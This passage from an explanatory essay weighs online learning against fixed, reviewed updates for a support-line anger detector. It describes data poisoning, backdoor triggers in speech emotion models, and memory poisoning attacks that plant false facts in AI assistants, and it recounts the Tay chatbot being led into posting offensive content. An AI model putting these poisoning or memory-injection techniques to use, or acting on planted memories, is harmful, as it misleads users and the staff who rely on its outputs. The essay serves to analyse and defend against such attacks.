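A newer method works without batches. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Emo-TTA*, started from CLAP, a model that compares sounds with written descriptions such as "This is a happy sound". They left CLAP's parameters alone and kept running statistics about each emotion beside it. The statistics consist of how common the emotion has been, the average features of its recordings, and the way recordings vary around those averages. After each new recording, the average for emotion $y$ becomes

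$$\mu_y' = \frac{N_y\,\mu_y + q\,\gamma_y F}{N_y + q\,\gamma_y}, \qquad q = e^{-\beta H}$$

Here $F$ is the recording's features, and $\gamma_y$ is the probability that the recording belongs to emotion $y$ according to the statistics so far. $N_y$ is the total weight of the earlier recordings assigned to that emotion. The factor $q$ reduces the influence of recordings for which CLAP's prediction was uncertain. Shi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 4.5, so the confident prediction in the earlier example, with an entropy of 0.17, would count almost 70 times as much as the ambiguous one. The method therefore learns little from an ambiguous recording, which also limits the harm that recording can do.

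Emo-TTA raised average accuracy over six speech collections from 32.57% to 40.47% with one audio encoder and from 31.37% to 38.02% with another. Most of the improvement came from learning how recordings vary. On three of the collections, accuracy averaged 40.05% with the full method, 38.40% with the emotions' average features frozen, and 33.64% with the estimate of variation frozen.

These gains are larger than those Dong and colleagues found for personalisation, but they start from a weak model that had not been trained on the collections. On dialogue from the television series *Friends*, the better version reached 20.17% with four emotions to choose from, less than the 25% expected from random guessing. Shi and colleagues also adapted to whole collections rather than to individuals, so the results don't show that the method would learn one caller's way of speaking.

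Neither study included hostile speakers, but the formula for Emo-TTA suggests that one would have the most influence early on. $N_y$ starts at one divided by the number of emotions, which is 0.25 when there are four. If the first recording has an entropy of 0.17 and the method assigns it wholly to anger, the average for anger moves 65% of the way toward it. Once $N_y$ has reached 50, the same recording moves the average less than 1% of the way. A theatrical performance on the first call could therefore distort the average for anger, while the same performance a year later would hardly change it. The statistics would also take a long time to adjust to an honest caller whose voice changes after an illness.

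### The experiment with lying annotators

Ferdinan and Kocoń tested the security argument on text. They used GoEmotions, a set of 58,011 Reddit comments that 82 people had labelled with 28 categories, including neutral. Up to five people labelled each comment. Because some emotions were very rare, Ferdinan and Kocoń combined the categories into four sentiment groups: positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral.

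The models had to predict how a given person would label a given comment, rather than detect how the speaker felt. This task suits a per-user model because readers disagree about the same words. Wozniak, Koptyra and colleagues (2024) found consistent gains from this kind of personalisation when they fine-tuned several language models on emotion and hate-speech data. Ferdinan and Kocoń asked whether it would also protect honest annotators from dishonest ones.

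They compared three designs, all built on the small language model DistilBERT. The baseline received only the comment and gave the same prediction for everyone. User-ID added a special token identifying the annotator to the text, so the network could learn that this person tended to read comments in a certain way. HuBi-Medium kept a separate list of 82 numbers for each annotator and combined it with the text as follows:

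$$\hat{y}(t,u) = W_{TU}\big(a(W_T x_t)\otimes a(W_U x_u)\big) + \sum_{k \in t} b_k$$

The features of the comment are $x_t$ and the annotator's numbers are $x_u$. The matrices $W$ are weights that all annotators share, and $a$ is a fixed function. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying matching entries, so an annotator's numbers can strengthen or weaken particular aspects of the text. The last term adds a learned value $b_k$ for each word in the comment, and all annotators share these values. The annotators' numbers start random and are adjusted during training.

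To simulate an attack, Ferdinan and Kocoń chose 15 frequent words, including "government", "religion", "guy" and "reddit". When a malicious annotator labelled a comment containing one of these words, the researchers replaced the annotator's choice with only a negative label, to teach the model that the words themselves were negative. They then measured accuracy only on honest annotators.

In the first experiment, every comment contained one of the words, and half of the annotators were malicious. The researchers varied how often these annotators lied, from never to half the time. At the highest rate, roughly a quarter of the training labels would have been false. Results are in $R^2$, where 100% means perfect predictions and 0% means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

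| | No false labels | Malicious annotators lie half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.87% | 13.56% |
| User-ID | 28.22% | 26.73% |

The baseline lost nearly half of its score, while User-ID lost about a twentieth. More than half of the baseline's loss came in the last step, when the rate of lying rose from 37.5% to 50%. User-ID also scored higher when nobody lied, which supports the argument from accuracy. These figures are the best of five runs for each setting, so they may somewhat overstate how well all the models perform.

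The difference probably arose because the identity token gave the network an easy way to account for the false labels. It could learn that certain people labeled anything about the government negative, and leave its predictions for everyone else mostly unchanged. The baseline could not distinguish these people from honest users, so it had to compromise between the two groups' labels.

The second experiment is closer to what a company would face and less favourable to per-user models. Only half of the comments contained one of the words. Malicious annotators now lied about every such comment, and they made up between zero and 50% of all annotators. Up to 30%, the three designs showed no statistically significant difference. At 40%, or about 33 people out of 82, both personalised models did much better than the baseline. At 50%, only HuBi-Medium still had an advantage.

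At low levels of attack, the baseline even appeared slightly better. Ferdinan and Kocoń attribute this partly to chance. The false labels always set "neutral" to zero, which at the 10% level happened to match what most honest annotators had chosen for the affected comments.

User-ID failed when 50% of annotators were malicious because it didn't separate people completely. Each comment had few annotators, so the network relied more on the text than on the identity tokens, and the false labels corrupted the text layers. HuBi-Medium held up better, with its score falling by about one point for each additional 10% of malicious annotators up to 30%, then by 2.4 and 3.1 points for the next two 10% increases. Ferdinan and Kocoń attribute this to its separate numbers for each person, which training can adjust more precisely than a single token, and to its word values, which absorbed changes that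 would otherwise have gone into the text layers.

So the protection appeared mainly in attacks much larger than most companies should expect. If 5% of callers lie, this experiment gives no reason to think that a per-user design would protect the other 95% better than a shared model. It might with more data or a different attack, but when so few callers lie, accuracy is the stronger reason to choose a per-user design.

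The experiment also differs from a support line in ways that could matter. Ferdinan and Kocoń trained in batches, going over a finished collection three times, so they didn't test online learning, where a run of false labels can arrive before any honest ones. The liars all told the same lie, a pattern that a model can easily learn to associate with a person. Honest people also often labelled the same GoEmotions comments as the liars, whereas a caller's false report on a support line may have no competing label.

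### Where a lie can still spread

The shared layers that let User-ID down are a weakness of most per-user designs, because there is too little data to train a whole network for each person. The simple anger detector can show how a lie gets through them. Suppose each caller $u$ has private weights $v_u$ in addition to the shared weights $\theta$:

$$p = \sigma\big((\theta + v_u)\cdot x\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the squeezing step in the original detector. If the company trains both sets of weights with the same step size, a false label changes each set by $\eta\,(y-p)\,x$. The first false label therefore affects other callers' scores exactly as much as it would in a fully shared model.

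The private weights start to help when a liar keeps giving false labels. They supply half of the change that brings the liar's score into line with those labels, and the updates shrink as the gap closes, so the shared weights end up moving about half as far as they would without private weights. Honest calls then move the shared weights back, and the liar's private weights change further to compensate. If liars supply enough of the data, the honest calls can't move the shared weights back far enough, much as happened to User-ID.

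Freezing the shared weights would stop one user's lies from affecting others, but some designs deliberately pool data from several users. Churamani and colleagues warn that adapting to many people individually takes too much computation, and suggest grouping similar users. A group has more data than any one person, but one member's lies also affect the others. A hostile caller might even get into a chosen group by imitating its members.

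New accounts are another weak point. Kocoń, Baran and Kanclerz, in *Multi-Modal Personalized Hate Speech Analysis using Differential Dataset Cartography*, learn a representation of each person from that person's past decisions about offensive content, so someone who has made no decisions has no representation. Ferdinan and Kocoń likewise assumed that the training data contained several labelled texts from each user. Until a caller has a history, the company has to use the general model, which misjudges unusual voices. A user with a bad record can also open a new account and start again.

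A hostile user could abuse the introductory sessions that Churamani and colleagues recommend in a similar way. These sessions depend on the person behaving normally while the system learns their baseline. A caller who shouted through the first few calls would get a baseline that included shouting. Someone who wanted to avoid being flagged later would therefore do better to misbehave during these sessions than after the baseline had settled.

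Even complete separation doesn't stop people from mistraining their own models. For the undergraduate thesis *Multimodal Emotional State Recognition for Personalized Responses*, Sathyanjana (2025) built a small system that estimated each person's usual emotional state from face and voice, then refined the estimate when the person picked emojis. Two-thirds of the participants agreed with the refined values, but the study had only ten participants, and they had no reason to lie. Someone who kept picking the wrong emoji would end up with a wrong estimate, and the system would have no more reliable source for correcting it.

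A user who deceives their own emotion detector can harm other people. In a music app that chooses songs by mood, the deception may harm only the user. On the support line, a caller who has taught the detector that screaming is normal will reach an agent who has had no warning, and the agent will be harmed. Moscato, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in hate-speech detection. Models fully adapted to individual preferences worked better for their users overall, but moderation that follows every preference may allow even the most dangerous content to spread. Their result concerns hate speech rather than emotion, but the same problem arises wherever other people depend on a personal model's output.

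Finally, the system has to know who is speaking. Churamani and colleagues suggest keeping a separate model for each person and loading the right one when the system identifies the user. They also imagine a single household robot that looks after an elderly person, helps other adults with chores and teaches a child. If it mistakes one of them for another, it applies the wrong model and may then train that model on the wrong person's data. A phone company that identifies customers by number would have this problem whenever a couple shares a phone or a teenager borrows one. An abusive partner with access to the phone could also spoil the profile on purpose.

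A company could freeze the shared weights, keep a small set of private weights for each account, and delete an account's private weights whenever it suspected a problem. A false label could then change the scores only for the account that supplied it. However, the shared weights would stop improving through use. If new phone software made every voice sound thinner, each account's private weights would have to adjust separately, and new callers would get the outdated detector until the company trained a replacement.

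## The case for keeping the model fixed between reviewed updates

If the phone company kept its anger detector fixed between reviewed releases, hostile callers couldn't retrain it overnight. Even if a thousand of them spent tonight shouting and pressing "I was not angry", the detector would score tomorrow's calls the same way it scored today's.

The company could also test the exact version that will take calls. With online learning, the first update after a test changes the parameters the company tested.

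Another argument for a fixed model is equal treatment. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes software that scores recorded job interviews. If an employer hires 50 people over two months, HireVue keeps the model unchanged throughout so that all the candidates compete under the same rules. An updated model can be used for the next group. On a support line whose model updated continuously, two identical calls could get different scores because of what strangers had marked in between.

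HireVue's interview software shows how a company can run a fixed model, but not how well such a model reads emotion, because it scores only the words in a transcript. Maurer (2021) reported in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* that the company stopped scoring facial expressions in March 2020.

A fixed model also makes complaints easier to investigate, because an engineer can run the caller's recording through the same version again and check whether removing the background noise changes the result. With online learning, the company would need a copy of the parameters saved at the time of the call. It needs the recording in either case. HireVue, for example, keeps all the raw data required to rescore interviews.

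### Whether developers train on users' data

A company with a fixed model can still train later versions on stored calls, as long as someone selects and checks the data first.

Developers' policies on training with user data differ, and some are unclear. Hume AI, which sells software that reads expression in people's voices, says on its *Privacy* page that by default it uses anonymised data from EVI, its voice-conversation product, to improve its models. Customers can switch this off, and can separately stop the company from storing recordings and transcripts. But on the same page, the company also promises not to train on data that customers submit through its API, the interface that connects their software to Hume's, and EVI has an API. Hume AI's *API Data Usage Policy* (2023) repeats that promise and adds that data for a custom model is used to train only that customer's model. Customers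 who want to be sure that their EVI data isn't used to improve Hume's models should switch off that use.

Amazon's Rekognition service can report the emotions that faces appear to show. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, Amazon may use the pictures and videos it processes to improve this and other AI products unless the business that pays for the service opts out. The people in the pictures can't opt out, and neither could callers to a support line that used Hume's software.

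Chat assistants that accept speech vary in the same way. According to *Do you use my voice messages to train your models?*, Mistral may train on voice messages from its free, Pro and student plans unless users opt out, but on those from business plans only if they opt in. For its commercial products, Anthropic deletes dictated audio after turning it into text and does not train on the voice, according to *What Personal data is collected when using dictation*, but it keeps the text for a time.

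### How a reviewed update works

Medical regulators have written a detailed template for this process. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of AI medical devices to describe the changes they plan, how they will develop and test them, and what could go wrong. Once the agency approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again for each one. A phone company could use the same method for an anger detector, even though the detector isn't a medical device.

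The company would start by choosing which calls to learn from. Suppose hostile callers make 1,000 of the 200,000 calls in a quarter. A random sample of 5,000 calls would contain about 25 of theirs. But suppose also that hostile callers always send corrections and only 1% of honest callers do. If the company sampled only corrected calls, about a third of the pool would be hostile. Corrected calls are the most informative, so the company might want some of them, but it should mix them with a random sample. Amazon's review tool similarly lets customers send either low-confidence predictions or a random percentage of predictions to human reviewers.

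The company also needs callers' consent to train on their calls, which is separate from consent to have the calls scored. The speech laboratory Kyutai asks people who donate their voices separately about publishing the voice and training on it, and offers to delete a donated voice from its public dataset on request. Deleting a recording doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it, so the company would need to keep a record of which calls it used to train each version.

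Trusted raters then label the sample again without seeing what the caller claimed. HireVue trained about 60 raters, gave them a written guide for each skill, and had two or three of them score every answer. The raters met regularly to keep their standards consistent. HireVue also rescored or removed answers on which raters differed widely. If developers of an anger detector removed disputed calls too freely, the detector would get the least training on the callers who are hardest to read.

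For training and testing, the FDA separates data into three sets. Developers use training data to set the model's parameters, tuning data to choose among a few trained models, and test data only to measure the result. The agency wants test data to come from different sites than the training data where possible. For the phone company, that could mean testing on calls from a branch whose recordings weren't used in training. The FDA also wants developers to set the passing standard before the test, so that a team can't lower it after a disappointing result.

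To compare the new version with the current one, the company can run both on the same $n$ calls. Let $b$ be the number that only the new version gets right and $c$ the number that only the current one gets right. The change in accuracy, and roughly how much it would vary by chance, are

$$\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

Suppose the new version fixes 90 errors in 2,000 calls and introduces 60. Accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.6, so the gain is probably not due to chance. But if 100 of the calls came from one region, and those calls included 20 of the new errors and none of the fixes, accuracy there would have fallen by 20 points. The company therefore needs a passing standard for each group as well as for the total. HireVue checks whether any group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's.

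Finally, the company can release the new version in stages, perhaps running it silently beside the old one first, then letting it handle 5% of calls, then all of them. Good test results don't guarantee that an update will work well in use, as OpenAI found when it withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025.

Updates can be reviewed without a person approving each one. The FDA guidance also covers devices that update themselves, provided the changes stay within the approved plan. A company could likewise retrain its detector every week but release the new version only if it passed a fixed set of tests. The protection would then depend mostly on the quality of the tests.

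### Fixed parameters with an external memory

A faster compromise is to keep the parameters fixed and store lessons in a memory that the model can search. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on the memories of AI agents, provides a convenient notation. Adapted to the anger detector, *MemoryDojo* (2026) gives

$$\hat y_t = f_\theta\big(x_t,\; \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)\big), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

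Before scoring call $x_t$, the system searches the memory $M_{t-1}$ for relevant notes (step $\rho$). The model $f_\theta$ uses the call and the notes to produce its score $\hat y_t$. After the call, the system uses the record of what happened, $\tau_t$, to write to the memory (step $U$). Changes to the memory can change the scores even though the parameters $\theta$ stay fixed, so testing the model before release covers only part of what will determine its behaviour.

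*Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system in which a fixed model wrote the steps for everyday tasks, such as visiting a zoo, and users pointed out its mistakes. For example, a user could say that people get into a car before driving it. The system stored this advice, looked it up when a similar mistake occurred, and passed it to a second model that made the correction. The second model produced exactly the expected correction 38% of the time with relevant advice, 3.5% with no advice, and 3% with irrelevant advice.

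The most thorough recent test is in customer service rather than emotion recognition. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) gave AI agents 97 banking tasks, each a conversation with a customer played by another model. The agents could search about 700 policy documents, and they succeeded only if they left the bank's database in the correct state. Each agent went through the full set of tasks four times.

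The researchers compared three agents. The first had no memory between attempts. The second learned after each conversation only whether it had succeeded. The third also received the correct sequence of actions whenever it failed. The agents with memory then wrote down a rule in the form "when this happens, do that". An agent that had failed without seeing the correct actions could record only what to avoid. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

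| Model | No memory | Told only success or failure | Given the answer after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

The three Mistral agents each solved between five and nine tasks in the first round. By the fourth, the agent that received answers solved 23 and the one that received only verdicts solved 14. Of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved, the agent that received answers solved 22 and the verdict-only agent solved five. But after solving a task, the verdict-only agent solved it again in the next round 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the agent that received answers.

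The rules also helped another model. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts using rules written by Sonnet, a higher rate than with its own rules. The phone company could therefore replace its detector and keep the memory.

These gains are large for systems whose parameters never changed, but they came on tasks the agents had already met. The researchers, who work for the company that makes the memory system, also ran each condition only once. More importantly for the support line, the feedback was always right. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback can be late, missing or wrong, but leave noise "outside this paper's scope". They suggest handling it with other features of their product, such as ranking rules by trust level. A bank's database can be used to check whether the agent opened the right account, but the support line has no comparable record for checking whether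 a caller was angry.

False feedback might do lasting damage in this design. The researchers told their agents never to contradict or weaken a rule labelled as verified, which makes sense when every verdict is correct. But if a caller supplied the verdict and lied, the same instruction would keep the agents from correcting the resulting rule.

### How a false memory spreads

Tandon and colleagues warned in 2021 that hostile feedback could pollute their system's memory. Attacks on newer assistants show this is a practical problem. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), researchers hid text in documents, web pages and code collections to make an assistant store a false fact about its user. The assistants stored it in up to 99.8% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. When an assistant later retrieved the false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of tests, depending on the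 model. The attacker doesn't need to do anything after planting the memory, and the same is true in *MemoryDojo*, where ordinary tasks continue after the insertion.

How far the harm spreads depends on who shares the memory. If each caller has a separate file, a false note such as "this customer shouts when joking" affects only calls from that account and the staff who take them. In a shared memory, a false rule such as "shouting about a bill is not anger" affects all callers and staff. *MemPoison* (2026) describes this risk in workplace assistants that summarise a group's messages, where any member can influence later answers to the others. Separate files can still be attacked, because an assistant may also read emails and web pages that other people wrote. If the phone company's system took notes from customers' emails, an attacker could corrupt a customer's file by forging an email, without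 ever calling.

An engineer can read a false rule and delete it, which isn't possible with changes spread across a model's parameters. This is harder if the system rewrites its notes. The system that Tablan and colleagues used merges duplicates and derives new rules from groups of old ones without human review, so a lie can survive in a derived rule after someone deletes the original. The company would have to track where each rule came from.

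Restricting what the system stores and retrieves would also help, but with some loss of performance on long tasks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that storing and retrieving freely improves performance on such tasks but gives attackers more openings, and that existing defences against hidden instructions cover only some of those openings. The most cautious choice would be to have staff approve shared rules before the detector can use them. That would be slower than automatic memory, but much faster than training and testing a new model.

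### What a fixed model costs

A fixed detector applies the same rules to every caller, but it will go on misjudging groups that its training data missed, such as callers with a regional accent. Voices vary with culture, context and disability. Merve Hickok, a lecturer on AI ethics, made the same point about facial expressions to SHRM, the human-resources association that published Maurer's article.

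HireVue concedes that critics could say its system might undervalue candidates who give very unusual answers. It replies that human interviewers might have rejected them too, and that employers can always watch the recording. Recordings are a weaker safeguard for a support line. Staff may notice when the detector sends them a calm caller, but nobody will listen to the recording of an angry caller it missed unless the company also reviews random calls.

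The way callers sound can also change between releases. HireVue updates its models about once a year. If the phone company did the same and needed two months to label, train and test, a change would take eight months on average to reach the detector, six months waiting for the next collection of calls and two months doing the work. Quarterly updates would cut that to three and a half months, but the company would have to pay for four rounds of review a year. Tablan and colleagues note that many organisations can't afford frequent updates, so their systems are no more capable on the last day than on the first.

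A fixed detector is also easier to practise against. A caller who finds a tone of voice that gets them ahead in the queue can keep using it, and share it with others, while that version is in service.

Waiting doesn't remove the risk of poisoning either. Raters can correct false labels, but they can't tell whether a caller's rage was genuine, and some attacks don't need false labels. Suppose a group of callers make many calm calls and always include the same odd phrase. Raters would rightly label every call "not angry", and the next version might learn that the phrase means calm. The callers could then scream at staff without setting off the detector, as long as they said the phrase. This would be a backdoor, a learned rule that stays inactive until a trigger appears. The company's tests would probably miss it because no other caller uses the phrase, and the rule would stay in place until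 the next release.

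## What hostile users have done, and how much bad data it takes

### Tay, BlenderBot 3 and Emma

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and suspended it 16 hours later. The company had designed it to write like a 19-year-old American and to learn from the people who talked to it. Some of them sent it racist and sexist messages, and it began posting similar ones to other users. By the time it went offline, Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute, too many for anyone to check in advance. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

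Many of the worst tweets by Microsoft's chatbot Tay required no learning from users, although the usual account is that hostile users taught it to be racist. If a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever came next, as would a model with the same feature that never learned from its users. It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft built this feature in or Tay picked it up. Other tweets were not copies. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered, "It was made up." It may have learned that from users that day or from text it was trained on before the launch. Without Microsoft's records, an outsider can't tell how much of the damage came from online learning.

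Tay is therefore good evidence that hostile users can organise within hours, but we can learn little from it about how many of them it takes to change a model. Not every chatbot attracts such users. Xiaoice, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had already held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident.

Messages sent to BlenderBot 3 give a better idea of how common bad behaviour is. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, had crowdworkers judge a subset of the messages that people sent the chatbot on its public website. The crowdworkers rated 31% of these messages as poor, for example because they were off topic, nonsensical or rude. They considered 42% of the poor messages, or about 13% of all those judged, rude or inappropriate.

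Neither figure measures the share of hostile users, because people change the subject in ordinary conversation and a few users may have typed most of the rude messages. On a support line, some callers will swear because their bill is wrong, and an anger detector needs examples of that. The 13% is a rough guide to how much abuse to expect on a public chatbot, but it is little help in estimating how many people would try to mistrain an emotion detector.

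A more recent example is Emma, a video avatar that has the face and voice of an actress and holds live conversations. The Seattle company Nuance Labs released it on 9 November 2026. *Emma AI Is Creepy as Hell. People Keep Talking to it Anyway* (Courquet-Lesaulnier, 2026) cites company figures showing that people had more than a million conversations with Emma and a second avatar, Nora, in two weeks. Many users tried to provoke or break Emma. *A tech lab has put its latest AI service avatar online* (Frances-White, 2026) cites a BBC report that Emma drew 70 million views on social media in a week, mostly for videos of people mocking its malfunctions. *AI Avatar 'Emma' Melts Down Into Screams and Laughter* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes a clip in which someone asked Emma to say the letter A 100 times, and it produced distorted sounds like screams and laughter.

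None of this shows that anyone changed how Emma treats other users. Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) attributes the avatar's manner to work with the actress, deliberate design and further training. It is unclear whether the company also trains on conversations with the public, so the taunting was abuse but isn't known to have poisoned the model. Even a model that doesn't learn from its users can malfunction when someone makes an odd request.

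If Nuance Labs did train on these conversations, it would have to be careful. Skinner (2026) reports in *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral* that adults can talk to Emma without creating an account. The company therefore might not know which conversations came from the same person. Viral clips also encourage strangers to try the same trick, so many near-identical provocations could arrive within a few days. Online learning is particularly vulnerable to such bursts.

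### What fifty false labels can do

Suppose the phone company's anger detector measures only loudness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neutral calls average 0.3 and angry calls average 0.7. The detector flags any call above the midpoint of the two averages, which is 0.5. Whenever someone marks a call neutral, the neutral average $m$ moves 2% of the way toward that call's loudness $x$:

$$m_{\text{new}} = m + 0.02\,(x - m)$$

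To keep things simple, the angry average stays at 0.7.

Now suppose fifty people in a row shout at 0.7 and mark their calls neutral. Each call closes 2% of the remaining gap between the neutral average and 0.7. After fifty calls, about 36% of the original gap is left:

$$m_{50} = 0.7 - (0.7 - 0.3)\times 0.98^{50} \approx 0.55$$

The boundary moves to the midpoint of 0.55 and 0.7, or about 0.63. The detector would have flagged an angry caller at 0.6 before the attack, but now it labels that caller neutral.

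A low, steady rate of false labels has much less effect. If 10% of the calls marked neutral are really angry, and they are spread evenly over time, the neutral average settles near $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.34$. The boundary settles near 0.52, however long the attack lasts.

The table compares several patterns, on the assumption that the loudness of angry and neutral calls follows a bell curve around each group's average, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

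| False labels among the calls marked neutral | Boundary | Angry calls missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 2% |
| Fifty, spread evenly over 10,000 calls | 0.50 | 2% |
| One in ten, indefinitely | 0.52 | 4% |
| Fifty, alternating with fifty true labels | 0.59 | 13% |
| Fifty in a row | 0.63 | 23% |

Fifty false labels can have almost no effect or make the detector miss ten times as many angry calls, depending on when they arrive. Each new call reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 2%, so a call from 100 calls ago counts for only 13% as much as the latest one. Attackers therefore need to supply a large share of the last hundred or so labels, but these can be a very small fraction of the month's total.

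The company might not notice the damage if it looked only at overall accuracy. If one call in ten is angry, the detector is right 97.7% of the time before the burst and 97.6% after it. The detector now misses many more angry calls, but the higher boundary also removes almost all of its false alarms on loud neutral calls.

How long the damage lasts depends on how quickly true labels arrive. If staff mark every neutral call correctly, 92 such calls bring the boundary back to 0.52. A company that takes 200,000 calls a quarter gets about 2,200 a day, so this would take just over an hour. About ten angry customers would call in that time, and the detector would miss, on average, less than one more of them than usual. The attack would therefore achieve little unless some of the fifty attackers used that hour to scream at staff.

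The outcome is worse if the detector learns only when a caller presses "I was not angry". Honest callers would have reason to press the button only after being flagged, so all their corrections would come from calls above the boundary. If those calls averaged 0.55, the neutral average would eventually rise to 0.55 and the boundary to about 0.63. Honest callers would then have done as much damage as the fifty liars, and the damage would not wear off. To avoid this, the company would also have to train on ordinary calls that nobody complained about.

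Attackers can also choose how loudly to shout. If all fifty screamed at a loudness of 1.0, the neutral average would reach about 0.75, higher than the angry average. The boundary would rise to 0.72, and the detector would miss 59% of angry calls. The company could limit the damage by ignoring extreme recordings, but it would learn less from callers who are naturally very loud.

Smaller updates would also help against bursts. If each call moved the average by 0.2% instead of 2%, fifty shouted calls in a row would raise the boundary only to 0.52. But the detector would take about 350 calls instead of 34 to make half of any adjustment, so it would adapt more slowly when new phone software changed how everyone sounded. Smaller updates wouldn't help against a steady trickle of lies, because the average would eventually settle in the same place.

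Ju and colleagues found that their safety classifier performed at about chance when half its training labels were flipped, but they left open whether errors would grow over repeated rounds of learning. In the loudness example, errors shrink. Suppose the detector starts learning from its own predictions after the burst, with the boundary at 0.63. It will mislabel 23% of angry calls as neutral, but if only one call in ten is angry, real neutral calls will far outnumber the mislabeled ones. The calls labeled neutral will have an average loudness of about 0.31, so the neutral average will fall back toward its original value. Errors might persist or grow if angry and neutral calls were harder to tell apart.

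A real detector would change more slowly than the one in this example, because real models use many features and usually change only slightly with each recording. A company can also avoid the problem of bursts by collecting labels for a few months and shuffling them before retraining, which would scatter fifty lies among thousands of other examples. Ferdinan and Kocoń trained on a finished collection in this way, which may be one reason their lying annotators did little damage until there were many of them.

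Shuffling doesn't help much if the falsely labeled examples all share an otherwise rare feature, as they do in a backdoor attack. Few examples from honest users have that feature, so the model can learn the false association without changing how it handles other calls.

### Backdoors in speech emotion recognition

In *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026) tested such an attack on emotion recognition. They added a short, quiet piece of synthetic speech to some of the training recordings and changed their labels to "angry". The added speech was meant to act as a trigger that would make the model label even a happy recording "angry".

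The researchers used four collections of emotional speech and four encoders: wav2vec 2.0, WavLM, data2vec and UniSpeech-SAT. They poisoned between 10% and 100% of the training recordings, in steps of 10 percentage points, and repeated each experiment three times.

The attacker wants the trigger to work, and wants the model to stay accurate on normal recordings so that the company doesn't become suspicious. The table gives results for both. Success is the share of recordings that the model labels "angry" once they contain the trigger, and the ranges cover the four encoders.

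| Collection | Speech | Emotions | Accuracy lost on normal recordings, averaged over poisoned shares of 10–60% | Attack success with 60% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANAD | Arabic, natural | 3 | 0.05 points | 88–100% |
| CaFE | French, acted | 7 | 2.83 points | 62–88% |
| CASIA | Mandarin, acted | 6 | 1.98 points | 38–56% |
| JL Corpus | English, acted | 10 | 4.60 points | 66–88% |

Average accuracy on normal recordings fell only from 86.99% to 84.63%, a loss that a company could easily blame on a difficult batch of data. The damage was more obvious in some cases, such as on the English recordings, where data2vec's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 67.6%.

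The trigger had little effect on a model that had not been poisoned. In one example on the French recordings, a clean wav2vec 2.0 model still gave the right emotion about 81% of the time when the trigger was present, while the poisoned model did so only 2% of the time. The poisoned model's errors were spread over a few wrong emotions, so the trigger hid the true emotion more reliably than it produced the one the attacker wanted.

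These results show that speech emotion models can learn backdoors, but not that a small amount of poisoned data is enough. The success rates in the table come from training sets in which most recordings were poisoned. On the English recordings, the attack's success rate against wav2vec 2.0 passed roughly 80% when about 40% of recordings were poisoned, and data2vec reached a similar level at about 50%. Huang and colleagues describe these shares as moderate, but few attackers could supply 40% of a company's training data. Even the lowest share they tested, 10%, would be 20,000 of the phone company's 200,000 quarterly calls.

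The table also makes the attack look somewhat harder to detect than it was. The accuracy losses are averages that include lightly poisoned models, while the success rates all come from heavily poisoned ones. A company facing the 60% attack might therefore see a larger loss of accuracy than the table shows. The success rates also count recordings that were already angry, so a perfect model with no backdoor would score 33% on a collection with three equally common emotions.

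A caller would have trouble meeting the study's other conditions. Huang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could choose recordings from the training set, add the trigger and change the labels, but callers control only their own calls. They could play a sound into the phone, whereas the researchers added theirs directly to the audio files. A quiet sound might be lost on a noisy line or in the compression used for phone calls.

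Whether callers control the labels depends on how the company collects them. If callers can correct labels with a button, an attacker could speak calmly, play the trigger and mark the call angry. If hired raters supply the labels, they will mark that call neutral, so the attacker would have to sound angry to get an "angry" label, which makes the attack much weaker.

This is because each update to the simple detector is proportional to the difference between the label and the score. If a calm call scores 0.05 and gets an "angry" label, the difference is 0.95. If a furious call already scores 0.95 because the caller is shouting, the same label gives a difference of only 0.05. The calm call therefore strengthens the detector's association between the trigger and anger 19 times as much.

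Like the callers with the odd phrase, an attacker trying to hide anger can get honest "not angry" labels by making calm calls. But the detector would already give most of those calls a low score, so each one would again have little influence. The attacker would need many calls, or calm calls that the detector mistakes for angry ones.

The way a company selects its training data can help an attacker. In the earlier sampling example, hostile callers supplied about 0.5% of a random sample but about a third of the corrected calls, which is well within the range that Huang and colleagues tested. A company that trained on corrections and accepted the callers' labels would give its attackers much of the control that they assumed in their study.

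Someone with access to the training files, such as an employee, a labelling contractor or a supplier of recordings, would meet the conditions more easily than a caller. Someone could also poison the encoder before the company downloads it. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoned pre-trained speech encoders passed vulnerabilities on to other tasks. Keeping the detector fixed would not help if the company had built it on a poisoned encoder.

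### Attacks on test-time adaptation

Hostile users can influence test-time adaptation through their recordings, even though the method uses no labels from users. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), Wu and colleagues showed that a small share of malicious pictures in a batch could make an adapting image classifier misclassify other people's unaltered pictures. The attack worked against six adaptation methods.

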